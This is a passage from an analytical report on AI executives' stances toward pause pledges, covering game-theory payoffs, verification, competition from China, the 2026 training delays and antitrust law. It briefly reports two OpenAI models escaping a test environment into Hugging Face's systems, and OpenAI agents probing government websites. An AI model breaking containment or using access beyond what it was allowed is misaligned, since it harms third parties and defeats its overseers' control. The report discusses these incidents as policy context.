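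The length of the delay also matters, because the 2025 statement would keep the ban in place until there is scientific and public agreement, which may never come. An executive who worries about lost cures could ask for the ban to expire on a set date unless governments renewed it. This would reduce the harm from delay but weaken the condition that the organisers cared about most.

All of this is consistent with the one-sentence warning that Google DeepMind's leaders signed in 2023. The warning didn't call for any delay, so Hassabis could sign it and still agree with Pichai.

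### Each company can look after its own safety

Zuckerberg has made the fullest case against a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had called on companies to "pace the frontier", and Altman, Hassabis and Musk had supported him. Zuckerberg responded in September 2026, telling NBC News, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination." He thought each laboratory should take the time it needs when it sees a problem, and that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

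He had set out the argument in a post on 15 September, which appears in full in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026). He wrote that people won't use AI agents that don't do what they ask, so companies have a strong incentive to align their models, or make them act as people intend. He added that companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Meta had held back Muse, its new AI agent, for several months to make it safer, and he pointed out that it had not first asked its rivals to do the same.

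The point about customers is right for many ordinary failures. If an agent books the wrong flight or leaks its user's messages, people will stop using it, and the company will lose money until it fixes the problem.

But people who are not customers can't punish a company by leaving. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Consumers had never had the chance to reject one of those models, which OpenAI described as "an internal-only research prototype" that it never meant to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

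Liability protects outsiders, but only after the harm, and only up to what a company can pay. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about possible harm to children from its social media platforms. The sum supports Zuckerberg's view that liability is expensive. But if the allegations were true, the prospect of paying was not enough to prevent the conduct. And a company that caused a catastrophe on the scale described in the 2023 warning would no longer exist to pay damages.

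The Muse delay is also limited evidence because it doesn't show what a company would do if a delay meant losing the market to a competitor. Zuckerberg later said that he had held Muse back because he wanted "a better product for people" and that this was also "the right thing for Meta", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. He still deserves credit for the delay, since Meta already had a version he considered quite good.

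Zuckerberg objects to coordination itself, so no rewording would get him to sign a call for a joint slowdown. He did not sign the 2023 warning on extreme risk either, so his argument does not conflict with anything he has signed on that subject. Meta does join collective statements on other subjects. Axios reported that in July 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models. In September Zuckerberg said he agreed with Huang that market pressure would hold companies accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

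A list of promises for each company to make separately might suit him better. Campaigners could base it on two points from his September post, and he would have trouble objecting. He recommended that other companies use independent evaluators, as Meta does in some areas. He also said that Meta had committed "the significant majority" of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. "Other labs can do this as well," he wrote. Campaigners would have to replace "significant majority" with a number, though, because a company of Meta's size could do a great deal of research with the remaining computing power.

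Some Meta employees disagree with Zuckerberg. Shengjia Zhao, the company's chief scientist, signed the employees' letter on 28 July, the day Zuckerberg called rival laboratories' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list from that day has 62 signers from Meta, compared with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Zuckerberg's refusal matters more now that Meta's models have caught up. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that the refusal ends any hope of pacing the industry, since a coordinated effort fails if one party does not comply.

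Microsoft's position is similar in one respect, although Suleyman sounds much more worried than Zuckerberg. On 6 November 2025, two weeks after the superintelligence statement, he announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that it would be "a crazy suicide mission" to "accelerate at all costs". In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he said the project had to be about "designing an AI which is subservient to humans".

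TelecomTalk, a minor technology site, also quotes him as saying further work should depend on proof that such a system "will remain safe". If he said this, he was asking for more than the statement does, since it requires scientific consensus, not proof, so it is odd that he did not sign. The most likely explanation is that he wants Microsoft to decide when the proof is good enough, while the signers want scientists and the public to decide. Microsoft had also only just got out of the contract that barred it from AGI research. Signing in October would have meant calling for a ban on the work it announced in November.

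### The danger is doubtful

Yann LeCun rejected the premise of all these texts while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He called the idea that AI threatens human existence "complete B.S.", and he thought it was too early to worry about superintelligence when nobody had any idea how to build something "smarter than a house cat". The Future of Life Institute had collected both remarks by the summer of 2025. He didn't make either of them in response to a request for his signature.

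LeCun's reason fits his conduct better than anyone else's reason fits theirs. It is a reason to reject the warning as well as the pause and the ban, and he signed none of them. He disagrees with campaigners about the facts, so they could change his mind only with evidence, not by redrafting a statement.

Meta can no longer easily argue that nobody knows how to build anything smarter than a cat, because that would contradict telling its investors that superintelligence is coming. Its AI division is called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg has promised people "personal superintelligence". Zhao has also signed a warning of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control.

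### A slowdown must not become capture or collusion

Altman returned to the subject in an episode of the podcast *Invest Like the Best* released on 28 July 2026, the same day as the employees' letter. He described the break-in at Hugging Face as the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said, so that society has time to adapt.

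He added that the slowdown must not "feel like regulatory capture for anyone", meaning that the rules should not benefit the large companies they regulate by shutting out smaller rivals, and that it must not "feel like collusion among the frontier labs". "That's going to take some work, and it's important to get right," he said, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times.

There is little evidence that this was Altman's reason for not signing the letter. He is not known to have mentioned the letter on the podcast. OpenAI officially endorsed it, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. Altman may have preferred to leave the endorsement to the company, or thought that a letter for employees did not need his signature, though Amodei signed it.

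His conditions also fit the letter quite well. A request to the US government is more public than a deal between the companies, and the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" and were looking for the option to have one later. (Whether an agreement between rivals would in fact be illegal is a matter for competition law, which has its own section below.)

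The worry about regulatory capture is harder to address. Critics suspect large companies of using safety rules to keep out competitors, and they will suspect the same of any statement the largest companies sign together. Drafters could exempt developers below a certain size or give smaller companies a say in the rules. That would still leave open how the slowdown would feel to a start-up about to grow past the limit.

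Altman's conditions would not have ruled out signing the 2023 warning, which proposed no rules. They might apply to the 2025 ban, since a company that already sells powerful AI would lose less from it than one still trying to catch up. But he has never made that objection.

### What outsiders suspect

Outsiders usually give simpler explanations. They think companies don't sign because a pause would cost them revenue and upset their investors, or because their lawyers tell them not to.

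The best evidence of investors' influence comes from OpenAI. The company's tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025, gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Every previous filing had included the word "safely", according to Fortune (2026). The change came as the non-profit that controlled OpenAI ceded almost three-quarters of its control to private investors and employees. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability, first noticed the missing word.

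The transfer of control matters more than the missing word, which someone may have cut only to shorten a sentence on a form. Investors who own most of a company would expect its chief executive to explain why he was calling for a ban on its main project. But the filing contains no reference to any collective statement, and no investor is known to have told Altman not to sign one.

Revenue explains the general pattern well, since companies have signed texts that required nothing of them and avoided those that would have stopped their work. But critics use the same motive to explain why companies sign at all. Meyer thought the 2023 warning flattered the companies, and some critics dismissed the 2026 letter as an attempt to keep out competitors. Because the motive can explain both signing and refusing, it is only useful if we can use it to predict which texts a company will sign. However, an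 executive who sincerely believed that AI is dangerous and that a pause would make things worse would make the same choices, signing the warning and refusing the pause.

There is even less evidence that companies have declined to sign out of legal caution. A signed warning might help a plaintiff show that a company knew its product was dangerous, and a broken promise to pause might lead to claims that it had deceived the public. A lawyer would have reason to worry, since states accused Meta of misleading people about harms in the case it settled over its social media platforms. But no public document connects any refusal to legal advice, and in 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, even though a plaintiff could use it as a highly damaging admission.

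## Does competition prevent companies from promising to pause?

Competition gives a company a good reason not to stop for long on its own, but a much weaker reason to refuse to promise that it will stop when everyone else does. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some of their work for weeks without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

### Why a careful company might keep going

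Suppose the most careful frontier developer stops training new models and the others don't. Its customers move to better models, its researchers leave for companies with newer systems, and within months a less careful company leads the field. Dangerous AI then arrives about when it would have anyway, but from a developer that takes fewer precautions. The company that stopped no longer has the strongest models to study and has less influence over other companies and governments.

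Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post for Anthropic's institute, that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". They write that one company could pause immediately, but that doing so would achieve little beyond changing who is in front.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that a leading company can improve its rivals' practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead.

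However, Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one. If the leading company stopped, it would therefore slow its rivals a little, because they would have less to copy, and it would keep some of its influence. The argument also depends on rivals being less careful, which every company can believe about the others.

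### A two-company example

In an example with invented payoffs, two equally strong companies must each choose to pause or race. If both race, each gets 2. If both pause, each gets 3, because the danger is smaller and neither falls behind. If only one pauses, it gets 0, and the result depends on what the other gets by racing.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
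| Company races | 4 (or 2.5) | 2 |

If racing alone gives 4, a company does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will pause, because it gets 4 instead of 3. It also does better by racing if its rival races, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Both companies therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

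If racing alone gives only 2.5, a company would rather pause when its rival does. Its choice then depends on *p*, the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing gives 3*p* on average, while racing gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Pausing is therefore better only if the company thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to pause.

More rivals make this harder. If any one of four rivals can spoil the pause, and each independently pauses with probability *p*, the chance that all four pause is *p*⁴. For that to exceed 80%, each must be about 94.6% likely to pause. A company that is 90% sure each rival will pause can be only about 66% sure that all four will.

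Which version is more realistic depends on how dangerous an executive thinks AI is. Winning alone is worth a great deal to an executive who thinks the winner can control what it builds, and much less to one who fears that the winner will lose control too. The chief executives who signed the 2023 extinction warning therefore have some reason to value winning less, although one of them, Amodei, also says he believes AI can be built safely.

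So far, each company has had to decide without knowing what its rival will do. A conditional pause pledge works differently, even when racing alone gives 4. Suppose each company can see immediately whether the other has stopped. If both have pledged, both pause and get 3. If only one has pledged, it keeps racing and gets 2, the same as if it had never pledged. With perfect checking, then, a company can't lose by pledging.

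Checking is imperfect, so a rival might cheat. Suppose a company scores 3 if it pauses honestly, 4 if it cheats unnoticed, and 2 if it cheats but the other company catches it early and starts racing again. Cheating then has a lower expected score than an honest pause only if the chance of early detection is above 50%.

The example leaves out the public, who would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. It also treats the rivals as equals, though a company a year behind the leaders could not spoil a short pause. Companies' decisions are not really independent either, and if the four rivals always acted together, the threshold would fall from 94.6% back to 80%. A company can also stop for six weeks and then reconsider, so it does not have to choose between racing and stopping for good.

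### What executives have said they would do

Hassabis gave his "I think so" at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him to imagine that all the other big AI companies were willing to pause the development of bigger models to give regulation and society time to catch up. The question therefore set competition aside. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that he had always dreamed of the companies collaborating scientifically as AGI approached.

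In July he proposed that developers share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch. If major risks emerged, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor.

Favaro and Clark write in their post that Anthropic would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did. They also want the verification systems to stop anyone from using a joint slowdown to get ahead in secret.

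The Stop the AI Race campaigners' objection to the word "expect" matters most to a rival deciding whether to stop. A rival that needs to be almost 95% sure that each competitor will stop is unlikely to gain that confidence from a forecast that Anthropic can revise.

Rivals can rely on a company's promise to pause only to the extent that breaking it would hurt the company. In 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause, so its rivals could not be certain it would keep a new one.

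*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, makes the opposite complaint, calling Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse. Zuckerberg's opposition to industry-wide coordination makes that prediction plausible. Still, a pledge that never takes effect would be useful if most companies made it, because everyone could then see which ones were holding out. A government that wanted a slowdown would also know which companies it had to compel.

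Competition may not be Amodei's main objection. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first is about competition, and the other two would apply even if every developer in the world agreed to stop.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. This is a good question because the answer would show whether better agreements could ever change Amodei's mind. Zvi presumes that Amodei would still oppose a full pause.

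Two months earlier, Amodei had given another reason, unrelated to competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense" at the time because researchers could not have used a pause well. He compared studying the risks of such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the closest he has come to explaining why he did not sign the pause letter.

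He now thinks extra time would be useful because current models can teach researchers a lot about alignment. But he uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and he says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. An executive can therefore support pacing and still refuse the campaigners' pledge.

Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, which is odd for someone who thinks pausing is infeasible. Zvi points out that he does not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong, or why it would then stop.

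### Why a pause is hard to check

A company that has paused needs to know that its rivals have paused too. Favaro and Clark compare the problem with nuclear arms control and think AI is harder, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The chips are also general-purpose, so an inspector could not tell from the building alone whether a data centre was being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

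Companies would also be tempted to cheat, since one that kept working in secret while the others paused could take the lead. Countries have solved similar problems. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. But they say the checks and trust behind such agreements took decades to build, and they do not think AI developers have that long.

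The companies would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. They have no common measure of a model's capability yet. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

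Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. They could check whether the company was following its stated rules for training as well as for finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for other companies, and has since begun working with evaluators.

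Using evaluators who work inside the company seems the most practical approach for companies that are willing to cooperate, because the evaluators can see what an outside inspector would have to guess. However, Zvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator at Anthropic also can't see what a company that refuses to take part is doing.

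Better technology might help with those companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up work on tools that would let parties who distrust each other check that an agreement is being kept, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. This is sensible because the tools take time to develop and building them commits nobody to a pause.

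Poor verification is a strong reason not to start a joint pause now, but a weak reason to refuse the pledge, because a chief executive could promise to pause once there was a reliable way to check on other companies. Favaro and Clark had already written that condition into their statement, so Amodei would only have to replace "expect" with "commit" to turn it into a pledge.

### What if China carried on?

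If every American company stopped, Chinese developers might keep going and overtake them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's argument that no slowdown should let this happen.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compiles the relevant estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead by distilling American models.

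If this is right, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Suppose distillation gives Chinese companies six months of progress, and US companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then be learning from models six months older, and the gap might hardly change.

US companies could also give up some computing power without losing the lead. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if the 13 months are spread evenly across them, each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

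These figures are rough. ChinaTalk's author says that there is little evidence behind the distillation estimate, and that Chinese companies seem closest to the frontier in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software by itself. That skill is the most useful one for building the next model, so an average lead of seven months may be too reassuring.

US companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that others harvest by 90–99%. If the safeguards keep working, America's lead should grow, but Chinese progress would then depend less on what American companies did, so a US slowdown would do less to hold China back.

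ChinaTalk considers limits on computing power or automated research, and longer delays before release, all of which stop short of a complete halt. If American companies stopped altogether for years, Chinese companies could catch up with the last American model and then surpass it. The estimates therefore support a months-long US slowdown, but not an indefinite one.

None of this rules out the conditional pledge. Stop the AI Race asks companies to pause if every other major laboratory "in the world" does so, and a company that made that promise could keep training as long as Chinese companies did. Competition from China makes the pledge less likely to take effect, but it does not make a company more likely to lose by making it.

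Some evidence suggests that a wider agreement is possible. Zhang Peng, the only AI company chief executive who signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, runs a Chinese developer. Amodei has also welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

But a hotline demands much less of the two countries than a joint pause would, and both sides reacted badly to Amodei's September proposal. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

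### The delays of 2026

A company can slow down alone despite competition, as Anthropic did in 2026. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches.

OpenAI's delays followed security incidents. In August it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported, it paused training of its most capable models after its agents had probed US government websites, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in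 training company's latest AI model*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Cost it has named |
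|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June 2026 | Much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August, longer for the largest run | No estimate known |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in new safeguards | No estimate known |
| OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September, with no return date known | No estimate known |
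| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | "Very substantial" |

Anthropic's latest delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei says will make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January.

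Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works.

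This is evidence against the claim that nobody is safer when only one company slows down. A thief who stole Anthropic's weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a less careful developer could use the weights to catch up. A delay that prevents such a theft protects people outside the company and may also preserve its lead.

The delays probably hurt the companies that delayed. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are seldom separated by more than a few months, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. While OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models, as someone who believes the companies are in a race would predict.

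But by 26 October Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had told prospective investors that it was delaying its own next round of pretraining. This suggests that a company that stops for a few weeks need not assume that everyone else will go at full speed. It is not evidence of an informal agreement, since neither company is known to have slowed down because the other had.

Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic either. It had held back Mythos for four months and still completed the largest initial public offering on record in November, raising about $81 billion. Its shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the latest delay. However, they had fallen the week before, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Investors could also have read about the delay a month earlier.

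Outsiders can't measure exactly what Anthropic gave up. As Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The blog's author still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

Companies also choose when to delay, and they are likely to pick a time when it will hurt them least. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November and kept selling them while it put off training the next one. A six-week delay might be much harder for a company that was short of money or a year behind.

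The six-week delay Amodei announced in November also doesn't show what a company would do if it had to stop for much longer. He wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is roughly nine to seventeen times as long as the delay, and much longer than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies.

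## Does competition law forbid rival companies from agreeing to slow down?

Competition law probably forbids rival companies from promising each other to slow down when no law requires them to. A company can legally delay its own model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, but rivals that agree to delay theirs may be breaking the law, even if they only want to prevent a disaster. No court is known to have ruled on such an agreement between AI companies, but in September 2026 a group of subscribers sued four AI companies for allegedly making one.

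### What the law prohibits

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists to keep sellers competing for customers. Sellers can avoid competing by agreeing on a price, or by agreeing to produce less, which also pushes prices up. If they agree to release new products later, customers have to wait and no seller loses business to a faster rival.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as limits on output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has the same form as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing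 to stop developing and releasing products.

A judge might still apply the rule of reason, since courts usually reserve per se treatment for arrangements they know well, and they have no experience with AI pauses. But a company would have to agree to a pause before knowing which standard a court would apply. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government decided not to, and private plaintiffs who won could recover three times their losses.

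The EU's rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers both formal agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, but sign nothing. The article specifically mentions limits on "technical development", and a pause on training would be such a limit.

The European Commission has punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology, even when they did not fix prices. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, it fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The Commission might see an AI pause differently, because a pause is supposed to make products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made theirs worse for the public.

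### The engineers who thought competition was dangerous

The most awkward precedent for a joint pause is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy engineering and endanger the public.

The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and only Congress could make an exception, so the justices didn't need to find out whether low bids made buildings less safe. They added that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also hurt people, and that courts could not deal with such dangers by giving manufacturers monopoly privileges.

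Like the engineers, advocates of a joint pause argue that competition makes companies careless, though the stakes are much higher with AI. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 decision arguably bars courts and agencies from weighing gains in safety against harm to competition.

However, the decision doesn't make every safety agreement illegal. The engineers had banned competitive bidding outright, without connecting the ban to any test or inspection. AI companies that tested their models together and held back those that failed would have a better case. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under this doctrine, companies may limit competition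 between themselves if the limit is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project.

Lawrence's argument works better for delays that result from joint testing than for an agreement only to pause. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made their position worse by talking about slowing down. He told Clubic that they could have proposed shared safety protocols, which would have slowed releases as a consequence.

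Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who have bought nothing from these companies. That is a good reason for Congress to make an exception. But a company's lawyer could not count on a judge to make one, since the Supreme Court has refused to make one for dangerous products in general.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

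*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and the others would stop work on similar models. They would resume once the danger had been investigated and the models met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk depends on what makes the companies stop.

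| Version | Why a developer stops | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides to, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It has promised the other developers | High, with a danger of per se illegality |
| Shared auditor | It has a separate contract with an auditor that tests everyone | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
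| Legal requirement | A statute obliges it to | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead explains that a pause is difficult because it needs firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, all of which are also evidence of an agreement. A plaintiff's lawyer would want the same proof that a rival wants before believing the others have really promised to stop.

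### What companies can do more safely

Rival companies can jointly ask the government for a law that would slow them all down. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after US Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, joint lobbying doesn't violate the Sherman Act, even if the law would hurt the lobbyists' competitors. The doctrine doesn't protect sham petitions meant only to harass a rival, or a private agreement to slow down without waiting for the law. A judge may also admit lobbying as evidence of the companies' aims. EU law has no doctrine of that name, but asking for legislation is not in itself an agreement to restrict competition.

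Companies can also watch each other and decide separately. The Supreme Court has described this kind of parallel behaviour as "not in itself unlawful". If Anthropic announces a delay and OpenAI then decides on its own to delay too, they have not made an agreement. But a costly delay may look suspicious if it only makes sense when everyone joins in. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a price-fixing case against casinos, partly because the casinos had allegedly acted against their own economic interests. A company that delays would therefore be wise to record reasons for delaying that don't depend on what its rivals do.

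Sharing safety information and setting standards are usually legal as well. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause a problem. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the statement as a model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents, but warns that discussing release dates or investment in training is much riskier.

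OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body for the industry, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The carmakers' case suggests that the body could set a minimum safety standard and let any company exceed it, which would be much easier to defend under competition law than an agreement not to exceed the minimum. Large companies could still choose a minimum that small ones can't afford to meet.

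The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives registered research ventures and standards bodies some protection, including from triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this protection "only partial" for an agreement to slow down. The act generally doesn't protect companies that restrict each other's research outside the joint project, as a training pause would.

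A company unsure whether its plan is legal can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents customers or states from suing, though a judge may take the agency's view into account.

Companies have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), but are not known to have published any.

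### The European exemption

EU law offers something closer to a safety defence. Under Article 101(3), companies may restrict competition if their agreement meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and the companies must leave substantial competition in the market.

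In 1999 the Commission used an earlier version of this exemption to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing the least energy-efficient models. It counted reduced pollution as a benefit, along with customers' savings on electricity bills. This helps the case for a pause, because people who don't buy a product can also benefit when it becomes safer.

The manufacturers could still compete to sell better machines, though. A pause on all new frontier models would stop the leading companies from competing on what matters most to their customers. The companies would also have to show that an agreement was indispensable, which is harder now that Anthropic and OpenAI have each delayed work without one. A short delay while they fixed a particular danger might qualify, since no company could easily wait alone for long, but an indefinite halt probably would not.

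In September, Europe's top antitrust enforcer said that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This doesn't settle how the Commission would judge a particular agreement to slow down, but it gives companies little encouragement to make one.

### Requests for legal cover

When Amodei called for industry coordination in September, he wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and thought the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors.

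Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

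OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, agrees that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. They are probably right about sharing information on threats, but that doesn't mean the companies could agree to train their models more slowly.

A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has the same gap. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from them, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. An exemption for sharing information would not cover an agreement to pause.

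Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, but only a statute could reliably protect companies from lawsuits by their customers. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring companies to stop at specified danger thresholds, though he doesn't expect one soon.

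### The subscribers' lawsuit

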